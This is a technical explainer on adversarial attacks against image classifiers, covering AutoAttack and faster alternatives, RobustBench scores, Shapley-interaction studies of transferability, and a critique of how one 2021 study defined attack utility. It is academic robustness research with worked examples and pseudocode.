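| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on an ordinary adversarially trained network, but at least one attack fails badly on each of the other networks. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only its largest internal activations, so its output jumps as the image changes, and gradients give little information about a function with jumps. FAB found no adversarial examples on this network, while Square Attack found them for most of the images.

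Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across the 49 networks, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. On most CIFAR-10 networks, adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point. Square Attack mattered most on MNIST, where it was the best or joint best on all nine networks.

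Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB because it was ineffective against the networks tested. The extra attacks are still useful because they are meant to catch defences that make gradients misleading.

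### Nearly the same result for less computation

The targeted runs take a lot of computation, so Al-Najjar and Jelasity looked for one untargeted run that does nearly as well. They found that Auto-PGD should use cross-entropy first and DLR, the rescaled margin, second. Their best attack, Variant A+, adds a short stage between the two. Each step of this stage pushes the image away from the class currently in tenth place by maximising the negative of targeted DLR. When the class in tenth place stops changing for most images, the attack switches to ordinary untargeted DLR.

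With one restart, a robust CIFAR-10 network kept 67.44% accuracy under the untargeted Variant A+ and 67.29% under targeted Auto-PGD. Variant A+ took 275 seconds and targeted Auto-PGD took 1,938. Across 12 combinations of network, dataset and distance measure, the two attacks were within 0.2 points of each other on all but one, a network for house-number photographs, where the gap was 0.70 points. Variant A+ was five to eight times faster when both attacks used one restart, but less than twice as fast when Variant A+ used five.

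If a single untargeted run with a better start breaks nearly as many images as targeted runs do, then the ordinary untargeted attack was missing adversarial examples mostly because its search started badly. Choosing a target is one way to correct that, but other ways take less computation.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues got a similar result with the difference in probabilities. For its first 25 steps, their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) either raises the highest wrong-class probability or lowers the true-class probability. It then uses the full difference for the other 75. The first stage is meant to prevent one logit from dominating the gradient and misdirecting the attack, which Antoniou and colleagues describe as a weakness of all the usual objectives, including DLR. On 29 networks, PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy in about 3% of the time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD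 gave a robust accuracy lower than AutoAttack's on all 29, by at most 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. Probabilities depend on the scale of the logits, so an objective doesn't have to ignore scale to do well on these networks.

The speed let them attack a million captioned web pictures. These have no ImageNet labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. By this measure, the robustness of five leading ImageNet networks fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on the web pictures. AutoAttack would have taken months, so they ran it on only 10,000 of the pictures, where it scored 0.1 to 0.8 points lower than PMA.

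The large drop doesn't mean that the usual scores are wrong by 40 points, because many of the web pictures probably show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network has no correct class to choose for such a picture, so its answer is weakly supported and easy to change.

### Current scores

RobustBench, the source of many of these networks, also ranks them by untargeted robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as the standard test. Because designers might fit their defences to a fixed test, RobustBench also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence and lists the lowest accuracy found.

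The top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is very large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The best network at this budget in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had 59.53% robust accuracy.

The second-placed network scores higher than the first under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It is the first-placed network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the internal features. When attackers replaced this operation with a smoother one for computing gradients, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The adapted attack therefore removed the entire 1.6-point gain that MeanSparse had shown under AutoAttack. MeanSparse also appeared to raise robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, from 42.67% to 44.78%, until an adapted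 attack lowered it to 42.25%.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network uses MeanSparse too, so an adapted attack may well lower its score.

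## The 2020 transfer study: equal perturbation size, utility as the result

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need the weights of the network being attacked. An attacker without those weights can make an adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers, as Carlini and Wagner's did. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) asked why some perturbations transfer and others don't. They suspected that a perturbation transfers badly when it relies on many pixels acting together, because such a combination may work only against the network used to make it. To test this, they gave every perturbation the same length and measured how far it moved the logits of a second network.

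### Perturbed pixels as players in a game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are the perturbed pixels and the reward is the margin. Let Ω be the set of all n pixels and let δ = x' − x be the full perturbation. For a subset S, δ^(S) keeps the changes to the pixels in S and sets all other changes to zero. The utility of S is the best wrong logit minus the true logit:

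v(S) = max_{k≠y} h_k(x + δ^(S)) − h_y(x + δ^(S))

The attack utility, U, is the margin on the attacked image, v(Ω), minus the margin on the clean image, v(∅).

The Shapley value divides U among the pixels. Imagine applying the pixel changes one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each one raises the utility. A pixel's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ_{S⊆Ω∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

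The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. The values of all the pixels add up to U.

The interaction between pixels i and j is the amount by which i's Shapley value rises when j's change is always present instead of always absent. It is positive if the two changes reinforce each other and negative if they get in each other's way. With only two pixels, it is

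I_12 = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For example, the two-pixel classifier from the discussion of MultiTargeted gives the clean image (0.50, 0.50) logits of 8 for the true class, 5 for class 2 and 0 for class 3. The untargeted attack raised both pixels by 0.10 and failed, while the run targeting class 3 lowered both by 0.10 and succeeded.

| | Both pixels raised | Both pixels lowered |
|---|---|---|
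| v(∅), no change | −3 | −3 |
| v({1}), pixel 1 only | −2 | −4 |
| v({2}), pixel 2 only | −2 | −3 |
| v({1,2}), both | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of pixel 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of pixel 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Interaction | 0 | 5 |

When the attack raises the pixels, each one adds 1 to the utility regardless of the other. When it lowers them, neither change helps on its own, and lowering pixel 1 alone reduces the utility because class 2 drops to 4 while class 3 rises only to 4. Lowering both takes class 3 to 9, above the true class. The two perturbations are equally large, but the pixels' effects on the utility depend on each other only in the second.

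The logits of this classifier are linear, so all of the interaction comes from the switch in the leading wrong class. The margin of class 3 alone takes the values −8, −4, −3 and 1, which give an interaction of zero. In a deep network, the logits are also nonlinear, which is another source of interactions.

### Averaging over all pairs

A perturbation of n pixels has 2^n subsets, far too many to evaluate. Wang and colleagues need only the average interaction over all pairs, which takes much less work. The Shapley values of all the pixels other than i add up to v(Ω) − v({i}) if i's change is always present, and to v(Ω∖{i}) − v(∅) if it is always absent. The difference between these sums is the total of i's interactions with every other pixel. The average over all pairs is therefore

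(1/(n − 1)) · mean over i of [ v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅) ]

They also divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid and treated each of the 256 regions as one player, so 514 evaluations of the network are enough for one perturbation. The average combines interactions of different orders, from those that depend on few other regions to those that depend on many.

### The same length for every perturbation

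Wang and colleagues measured interactions on the source network, where they made the perturbation. They measured its effect on a second network, with logits h^(2), as the transfer utility:

[ max_{k≠y} h_k^(2)(x') − h_y^(2)(x') ] − [ max_{k≠y} h_k^(2)(x) − h_y^(2)(x) ]

A perturbation can have high transfer utility without causing an error. One that moves the second network's margin from −7 to −1 has a transfer utility of 6 but causes no error, while one that moves it from −1 to 1 has a transfer utility of only 2 but causes one. Transfer utility also depends on the scale of the logits, so its values on two different networks aren't directly comparable.

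The perturbations need to be equally large because interactions grow with size. For a small perturbation,

I_ij ≈ δ_i H_ij δ_j

where H_ij is the rate at which the effect of pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Doubling every pixel change leaves the pattern the same but makes every interaction about four times as large. Larger perturbations also tend to transfer better. If sizes varied, interactions and transfer would therefore tend to rise together, which could hide the negative relation that Wang and colleagues were looking for.

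The attacks in the 2020 transfer study minimised −L(x', y) + c·‖δ‖_p^p, where p was 2 or 5 and c took a range of values. Each combination of p and c gives a somewhat different perturbation. Every attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and stopped when the l2 norm of its perturbation reached a constant τ, chosen so that the attacks had nearly converged by then.

This rule compares perturbations by their l2 length, whereas an l-infinity budget limits the largest pixel change. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 1/255 gives an l2 length of 0.22, and so does changing only 48 values by 8/255. The rule treats these perturbations as equal, although the largest pixel change is eight times bigger in the second. The attacks with p = 5 penalised large changes more heavily, so the settings probably differed in their largest pixel change.

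The rule doesn't equalise utility on the source network either. Because v(Ω) is a term in the interaction formula, a perturbation that works better on the source network may show more interaction partly for that reason. The 2021 interaction study avoided this problem by setting the utility to a fixed value.

### One long step or many short ones

The suspicion about interactions came from comparing one-step and multi-step attacks. Earlier research had found that perturbations made in many steps transfer less well, apparently because they fit the source network too closely. Wang and colleagues gave the one-step attack a step as long as all the short steps together. If g is the gradient at the clean image and H is the matrix of the H_ij, one step of length αm produces the perturbation αm·g, while m steps of length α produce approximately

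αm·g + (α²m(m − 1)/2)·Hg

The extra term appears because each later gradient is computed after earlier steps have changed the pixels. Each later step pushes every pixel in the direction that those earlier changes have made more effective, so the changes reinforce one another. Wang and colleagues prove that the average interaction is at least as large with many steps as with one. The proof omits the sign function and clipping and assumes that the entries of H are small, so it applies only approximately to l-infinity PGD.

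Wang and colleagues describe the match in step length as rough. The match is good if the gradient stays about the same size throughout, as they expect for objectives based on logits. Under untargeted cross-entropy, the gradient grows as the true class loses probability, so the short steps can add up to a longer perturbation, which can show more interaction just because it is larger. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to perturbations of equal l2 length. Wang and colleagues' 2020 measurements on two networks also used perturbations of equal size, and the multi-step ones still tended to have larger interactions than one-step perturbations or random noise.

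### The correlation with transfer

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet validation images and four networks, ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. They tested perturbations made on each ResNet against the DenseNets, and perturbations made on each DenseNet against the ResNets. For each pair of networks, they plotted average transfer utility against average interaction, with one point per setting of c and p. The correlation was negative, so settings that produced more interaction tended to produce less transfer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 images and described the correlation as strong.

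This is only moderate evidence for the explanation. Each point averages over all the images, so the plots compare attack settings and don't show that interactions predict which individual perturbations will transfer. Changing c also changes other properties of the perturbation, such as its largest pixel change, and any of these could explain the differences in transfer.

Another check comes from two existing methods for improving transfer, neither of which was designed to reduce interactions. The variance-reduced attack (VR) averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to gradients that flow through a network's shortcut connections. Each cell below gives the average interaction on the source network, followed by the success rate on Inception v4 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

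| Source network | PGD | VR | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422, 24.2% | 0.097, 58.3% | −0.012, 59.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926, 27.7% | 0.270, 62.1% | 0.037, 60.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909, 38.3% | 0.242, 79.0% | 0.395, 62.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784, 37.6% | 0.137, 76.3% | 0.308, 71.9% |

SGM and VR both have much smaller interactions than PGD and transfer much better. Interactions are less useful for ranking the two. On ResNet-152, SGM has smaller interactions than VR but transfers slightly worse to Inception v4. On DenseNet-201, SGM has larger interactions but fools ResNet-152 on 93.5% of images, compared with 89.0% for VR.

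### Penalising interactions

If interactions hurt transfer, an attack that avoids them should transfer better. Wang and colleagues changed the objective to

L(x', y) − λ · (average interaction)

with λ = 1 for ResNet source networks and λ = 2 for the others. For these tests they did use an l-infinity budget, with ε = 16/255 and 100 steps of 2/255. The table gives the share of images on which the second network made any error.

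| Source network | Second network | PGD | PGD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception v4 | 24.2% | 54.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 together | ResNet-152 | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| The same three | Inception v4 | 60.5% | 78.0% |

With a single source network, the penalty raised the success rate by 7 to 30 percentage points on every network to which the perturbations were transferred in this comparison. It also helped against three adversarially trained networks, raising the success rate of perturbations from ResNet-34 from 5–11% to 15–30%. When the attack used three source networks at once, the penalty made it less successful on ResNet-152, which was one of the three, and more successful on Inception v4, which was not. This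 is consistent with the penalty reducing overfitting to the source networks.

These gains are large, but it's less clear that smaller interactions caused them. Perturbations made with the penalty alone, without any classification loss, still transferred moderately well, so the penalty is partly an attack itself. The two versions also had the same ε but not necessarily the same l2 length, so the test lacks the matching that Wang and colleagues considered necessary for comparing interactions.

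The version with the penalty also used more computation than plain PGD, because each step used 32 random groups of regions and each group needs two extra evaluations of the network. Longer runs probably wouldn't have helped plain PGD much, though, because Wang and colleagues already scored each method at a favourable step. For each image, they used the step at which the other images' perturbations transferred best. A real attacker couldn't choose the step this way without seeing the second network's outputs, so the success rates are somewhat optimistic for both versions.

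### Why a chosen class transfers badly

All these attacks were untargeted. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had already found that making a second network give a chosen wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer at all. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples optimised on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of the images, while targeted examples from existing methods almost never made another network predict the target label. When targeted examples were optimised on several networks at once, a large share of them did.

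Liu and colleagues also matched their untargeted methods by size, using the root-mean-square pixel change (the l2 length divided by √n). This change was about 23 levels out of 255, more than any perturbation with ε = 16/255 can reach. Examples with a change below 2 levels still fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

Part of the gap exists because a targeted attack has a stricter goal on any network. Liu and colleagues also chose target classes very different in meaning from the true class, which made the targeted attack even harder.

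Zhang and colleagues point out that trained networks usually agree on the true class but often disagree on the runner-up, and they use this to explain why some untargeted perturbations transfer badly. If the source network ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack mostly raises the score for "dog", which does less damage on a network that ranks "horse" second. This explanation should apply even more to targeted attacks, which always push towards a single class.

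### More steps and a simpler objective

Targeted attacks also looked weaker than they were because researchers stopped them too early. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that untargeted transfer levels off quickly, while targeted transfer keeps improving long after the usual limit of about 20 steps. They also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler objective, the target class's logit h_t(x'). Their attacks used ε = 16/255 and three standard aids to transfer: momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing of the image. The targeted success rates below are for perturbations made on ResNet-50.

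| Steps | DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | DenseNet-121, target logit | Inception v3, cross-entropy | Inception v3, target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.3% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 300 | 42.6% | 72.5% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

After 20 steps the objectives look almost equally good, but after 300 the target-logit objective does far better. Success still depends heavily on the network the attack is transferred to, and even the better objective rarely works on Inception v3.

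Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to cross-entropy's gradient, which, unlike the plain logit's, shrinks once the source network is confident in the target. This can't be the whole explanation, because their attacks take sign steps, which depend little on the gradient's size. They also found that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, whose gradient doesn't shrink either, transfers consistently worse than the plain logit.

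The direction of the gradient probably matters too. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both use part of each step to lower the logits of the classes that compete most with the target on the source network, and those classes may be different on a second network. The plain logit objective only raises the target's logit.

The advantage of the logit objective depends on the target's rank on the clean image, as Zhao and colleagues' targeted transfer rates show.

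| Objective | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 25.1% |
| Target logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy does better when the target is the model's second-ranked class, and much worse when the target is far down the ranking. The budget can also change which attack does better. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with TTP, a method that trains an image generator for each target class. On perturbations transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP led the logit attack 79.6% to 75.9% at ε = 16/255, but trailed it 37.5% to 44.5% at ε = 8/255.

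Their test on Google's image-recognition service gives the cleanest comparison of the two goals. They made targeted perturbations for 100 images on four networks together and checked the labels that the service returned. With the logit objective, the labels included the target class for 18% of the images and omitted the true class for 51%. Both figures come from the same perturbations, so size and computation are equal and only the definition of success differs. Perturbations made with cross-entropy also removed the true class for 51% of the images but produced the target for only 7%, so the two objectives are equally good if only untargeted success is counted.

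### Recent comparisons

Later methods have improved targeted transfer, but success rates still differ widely between networks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes a finished perturbation and averages the intermediate results. With random targets and cross-entropy, this raised the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 from 11.3% to 50.3% on VGG-16, but only from 2.3% to 16.2% on Inception v3.

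*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a mean success rate of 87.06% for targeted attacks and 87.07% for untargeted ones across a range of image classifiers. If any wrong answer counted as a success for both kinds of attack, similar rates would be expected, so they are weak evidence that chosen labels transfer as easily as arbitrary errors. For transferred attacks, the success rates of the two kinds correlated at only 0.39, so a network's vulnerability to one kind poorly predicts its vulnerability to the other.

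Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that transfer research still lacks a standard evaluation framework, and that this may have biased assessments of existing attacks.

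## The 2021 interaction study: two definitions of attack utility, both set to 8

The 2020 transfer study gave all its perturbations the same length and measured how far they moved the logits. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which shares several researchers with that study, examines which interactions between parts of an image an attack disrupts. Stronger attacks disrupt interactions more, so a fair comparison needed attacks of similar strength. The researchers therefore ran untargeted and targeted PGD until the attack utility on every image was about 8, and let the size of the perturbation vary. But they defined utility differently for untargeted and targeted attacks, so the two values of 8 are not equivalent.

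### The settings and the two formulas

Ren and colleagues attacked ImageNet validation images on standard and adversarially trained versions of six network designs, including ResNet-18, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They used ε = 32/255 and steps of 2/255, so an attack that starts from the clean image needs at least 16 steps to reach a face of the box. This budget is eight times the 4/255 that researchers now commonly use to test robust ImageNet networks. It is only an upper limit, because an attack that reaches a utility of 8 early can stop well inside the box.

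For the untargeted attack, utility is the fall in the true class's logit:

U = h_y(x) − h_y(x')

For the targeted attack, it is the rise in the target's margin over the true class:

U = [h_t(x') − h_y(x')] − [h_t(x) − h_y(x)]

Softmax makes p_t/p_y equal to exp(h_t − h_y), so a targeted utility of 8 means the attack multiplies this ratio by e^8, or about 3,000. An untargeted utility of 8 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probabilities, because the formula leaves out every logit but one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had used the same formulas, settings and value in an earlier version, *Game-theoretic Understanding of Adversarially Learned Features*. They don't explain why they chose 8.

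PGD doesn't maximise either utility directly. It usually increases the cross-entropy, and the researcher then measures the utility of the resulting image. An untargeted attack can raise the cross-entropy enough to change the answer and still have almost no utility. On the four-pixel classifier, the untargeted attack changed the answer almost entirely by raising h_2, so its utility by this formula is only 0.05. The targeted attack failed, but its utility is 1.10. On the two-pixel classifier, the true logit is 8 for every possible image, so any perturbation has zero untargeted utility, even one that changes the answer.

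### The target comes from the untargeted attack

Ren and colleagues set the target for each image to the wrong class that the untargeted attack had reached, so the two attacks share the image, the true class and the wrong class. This is a sensible control, because a random target would have mixed the effect of the goal with the effect of a harder class. It also guarantees that the target is within reach, since the untargeted attack has already found a point in the box that the network assigns to that class.

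The drawback is that untargeted PGD tends to end in a class the model already scored highly on the original image, so most of these targets are easy to reach. Two attacks that start from the same image and end in the same class may also take nearly the same path. Similar effects from the two would therefore be weak evidence about attacks toward a distant class, such as the least likely one.

The rule also works only if the untargeted attack causes an error. Suppose the true class's logit is 20 above the next highest, and the attack lowers it by 8 without changing the others. The utility is 8, but the network still gives the right answer, so there is no wrong class to use as a target. A longer untargeted run might produce one. Ren and colleagues don't say whether they took the target from the matched attack or from a longer run.

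### Two different eights

In this example, an image has clean logits of 12 for the true class, 7 for the target and 3 for another class. The last two columns show the values of both formulas after each attack.

| | True | Target | Other | Fall in true logit | Rise in target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 12 | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| Untargeted result | 4 | 9 | 3 | **8** | 10 |
| Targeted result | 8 | 11 | 3 | 4 | **8** |

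Each attack has a utility of 8 by its own formula (in bold). But the untargeted attack raised the target's margin by 10, from −5 to 5, while the targeted attack raised it by 8, from −5 to 3. The targeted attack lowered the true logit by 4, half as much as the untargeted attack did.

The two formulas are related by

rise in margin = fall in true logit + rise in target logit

An untargeted utility of 8 therefore means that the margin changed by 8 plus the gain in the target's logit. If the target's logit had fallen from 7 to 5 instead of rising to 9, the untargeted utility would still be 8, but the margin change would be 6. Cross-entropy pushes the leading wrong logits up relative to the true one, so a gain is more likely than a loss. The untargeted attacks in this study were probably somewhat stronger than the targeted ones, as measured by margin change.

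How much the untargeted formula misses may also depend on how the network was trained. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) divided targeted perturbations into groups of pixels that act together. They then removed one group at a time and checked whether the true logit or the target logit changed more. The table gives the share of groups that mainly lowered the true logit, for one dataset of bird photographs and one of everyday objects.

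| Photographs and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 62.8% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Birds, adversarially trained | 77.9% | 68.4% | 82.8% |
| Objects, standard | 34.9% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Objects, adversarially trained | 55.3% | 63.1% | 48.2% |

The share is higher on the adversarially trained network in all six comparisons. Raising the target class's score therefore seems to account for more of an attack's effect on standard networks than on adversarially trained ones. The untargeted formula ignores this part of the effect, so an untargeted utility of 8 would tend to correspond to a larger margin change on a standard network. The evidence is indirect, because these perturbations came from targeted l2 attacks and the table counts groups without weighting them by the size of their effect.

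### A utility of 8 can leave the answer unchanged

The final margin under the targeted formula is the utility U minus the true class's lead on the clean image. The table shows the outcome at U = 8 for four values of that lead, assuming all other classes have negligible probability.

| Clean lead over the target | Final margin | Network's answer | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | target | 6.69 |
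| 5 | 3 | target | 3.04 |
| 8 | 0 | tie | 0.69 |
| 10 | −2 | true class | 0.13 |

If the correct class leads by 10 on the clean image, the network still classifies the image correctly when the attack reaches the required utility of 8. Carlini and Wagner's κ instead fixes the final margin and lets the change vary.

A study of an attack's effects can reasonably include unsuccessful attacks. The last column is a bigger problem, because Ren and colleagues computed the interactions from log p_y, the logarithm of the true class's probability, and not from the logits used in either utility formula. They proved that the whole network output is the sum of the regions' separate effects and the suitably weighted interactions between regions. An attack's effects on the interactions and on single regions therefore add up to its total effect on log p_y, which is the rise in cross-entropy.

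Setting U to 8 doesn't make this total equal. It ranges from 0.13 to 6.69 in the table. In the worked comparison, it is 5.00 for the untargeted attack and 3.04 for the targeted one. If the untargeted attack showed larger changes in interactions on such an image, the simplest explanation would be that it had a larger total to divide.

### Shift and scale

Adding a constant to every logit on every image changes neither utility, but adding it only on the attacked image changes the untargeted one. Suppose an attack lowers all three logits in the example by 8, to 4, −1 and −5. Every probability stays the same, so the attack has achieved nothing. The targeted utility is correctly zero, but the untargeted utility is 8. If we instead add 10 to each logit of the untargeted result, the logits become 14, 19 and 13. The network makes the same mistake with the same confidence, but the untargeted utility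 drops from 8 to −2.

Shifts this extreme are unlikely in a network trained with cross-entropy. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent by itself doesn't change the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes, and weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. The average of ImageNet's 1,000 logits should therefore stay nearly constant from image to image. An attack can still move the logits of the true class and similar classes together. If it weakens the features that all dogs share, the logits of a hundred breeds may fall together. The true logit could then drop by 8 while its lead over the breeds most likely to replace it hardly changes.

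Both utilities also grow with the scale of the logits, which matters when comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one, since the latter is usually less confident. Suppose the true class leads the target class by 10 on the standard network and by 4 on the adversarially trained one. A targeted utility of 8 leaves the true class 2 ahead on the standard network, which still classifies the input correctly, but puts the target 4 ahead on the adversarially trained network. A shared value of 8 is therefore easier to defend for comparing two attack goals on one network than for comparing two networks.

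### Bringing one image to 8

Ren and colleagues say only that they controlled each perturbation to have a similar utility of 8. They give no stopping rule, tolerance or maximum number of steps for these attacks, although they give rules for other experiments in the study. When they tested whether hiding some pixels undoes an attack, they stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. When they tested whether a second attack could restore the original image, they ran both attacks for 10 steps. The published version, *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*, links to their code, where anyone repeating the experiment can look for the missing rule before choosing one.

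One workable procedure runs PGD until the utility first reaches 8 and then shrinks the perturbation to remove the overshoot.

```
match(x):
    x' = x
    repeat up to T times:
        x' = one PGD step from x', clipped to the box
        if U(x') >= 8:
            return shrink(x, x')
    return "not reached"
```

shrink(x, x'):
    if U(x') <= 8 + tolerance: return x'
    low = 0, high = 1
    repeat up to 20 times:
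        s = (low + high) / 2
        z = x + s * (x' - x)
        if |U(z) - 8| <= tolerance: return z
        if U(z) < 8: low = s
        else: high = s
    return "no match"
```

The second part is a bisection on s. The utility is zero at s = 0, which is the clean image, and more than 8 at s = 1. It changes continuously in between, so it must equal 8 somewhere, and each round halves the interval that contains such a point. A round takes one forward pass and no gradient. The resulting image is always valid, because every pixel lies between its clean value and its attacked value.

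Suppose the targeted attack on the four-pixel classifier must reach a utility of 1.00, with a tolerance of 0.01. The first PGD step gives 0.70 and the second gives 1.10, so the PGD steps stop and the bisection begins.

| Round | s | Utility | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | raise s |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.825 | raise s |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.963 | raise s |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.031 | lower s |
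| 5 | 0.906 | 0.997 | accept |

The accepted perturbation is about 91% of the original. On a deep network, a perturbation that has shrunk a lot may no longer resemble anything PGD would produce. A researcher who wants to stay closer to the attack's path can instead bisect between the last two PGD images, since the utility crosses 8 between them.

### How close is close enough

"Similar" could mean within 0.1 of 8 or within 2. Under the targeted formula, a utility difference of 1 changes the ratio p_t/p_y by a factor of 2.7, while a difference of 0.1 changes it by about 10%.

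Without the bisection, the attack would stop as soon as utility reached 8 and never end below it, so the errors wouldn't average out. The overshoot also tends to be larger when each step raises utility more. For example, an attack that gains 3 per step stops at 9, while one that gains 0.5 stops at exactly 8. Utility usually rises faster on standard networks than on adversarially trained ones, so standard networks would tend to end up with higher utilities. Both groups would still count as "about 8", and part of any difference between them would come from the stopping rule.

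A small tolerance takes a few forward passes per image, so there is little reason to accept a large one. Ren and colleagues don't report the mean and spread of the final utilities for each goal and each network, which would show whether the match worked.

### Images that never reach 8

Some images can't reach the required utility within the budget, however long the attack runs. For the four-pixel classifier with ε = 0.10, the lowest true logit anywhere in the box is 1.60, compared with 2.05 on the clean image, so the untargeted utility can't exceed 0.45. The targeted attack reached 1.10. A researcher who matched utilities at 1.00 would therefore keep this image for the targeted attack but lose it for the untargeted one.

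The simplest response is to drop such images, but this can reverse a result. Suppose that in a study of 1,000 images, the targeted attack reaches a utility of 8 on all of them and the untargeted attack reaches it on only the 700 easier ones. The table gives the average l2 length of the matched perturbations.

| Attack | 700 easier images | 300 harder images | Average over matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
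| Targeted | 6 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Untargeted | 7 | never reaches 8 | 7.0 |

On the images that both attacks could bring to a utility of 8, the untargeted attack needed larger perturbations than the targeted one. Its average perturbation is smaller, 7.0 against 7.8, only because that average leaves out the hard images, on which it failed to reach 8.

Comparing the attacks on the 700 shared images gives the right order, 6 against 7, but the result applies only to images that are easy to attack. Comparing networks on shared images can also mislead, because an adversarially trained network will probably have more images excluded than a standard one, leaving largely the images on which its training helped least.

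Other remedies have drawbacks. A larger ε keeps more images but allows changes that people would notice, and 32/255 is already an eighth of the pixel range. A lower required utility, such as 4, also keeps more images but leaves more of them correctly classified. Repeating the analysis at both 4 and 8 would show whether the missing images matter. If the result of interest is the l-infinity size of the perturbation, the researcher can keep every image and compare medians. An image that can't reach 8 within the budget needs a perturbation larger than ε, so the median is known as long as more than half of the images reach 8. This doesn't work for interactions, because failing to reach 8 gives no bound on their value.

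The budget of 32/255 probably kept the number of excluded images small for standard networks. Ren and colleagues don't say how many images they excluded, if any, so it's hard to judge the effect on adversarially trained networks.

### Other definitions from the same group

Between 2020 and 2022, the group defined the effect of an attack in several ways. The table applies each definition to the two results from the worked comparison.

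| Study | Goal | Definition | Untargeted result | Targeted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 transfer study | untargeted | rise in the best wrong class's margin | 10 | 8 |
| Ren and colleagues | untargeted | fall in the true logit | 8 | 4 |
| Ren and colleagues | targeted | rise in the target's margin | 10 | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | targeted | rise in the target's margin | 10 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | untargeted | rise in the classification loss | 5.00 | 3.04 |

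Wang and colleagues used the same kind of game between pixels as the 2020 transfer study, but defined the reward as the target logit minus the true logit. Their total reward is exactly the targeted utility in the 2021 interaction study. They analysed only targeted attacks, so they needed only one formula.

The fall in the true logit is the only definition in this table that ignores the wrong classes, and the only one that can change when the same constant is added to all of the attacked image's logits. The group had already used a margin for untargeted attacks in 2020, so a suitable alternative was available. The formula may follow the usual description of the two goals, in which an untargeted attack pushes the true class down and a targeted attack also pulls the target up. That describes what the attacker wants, but untargeted PGD also raises wrong logits.

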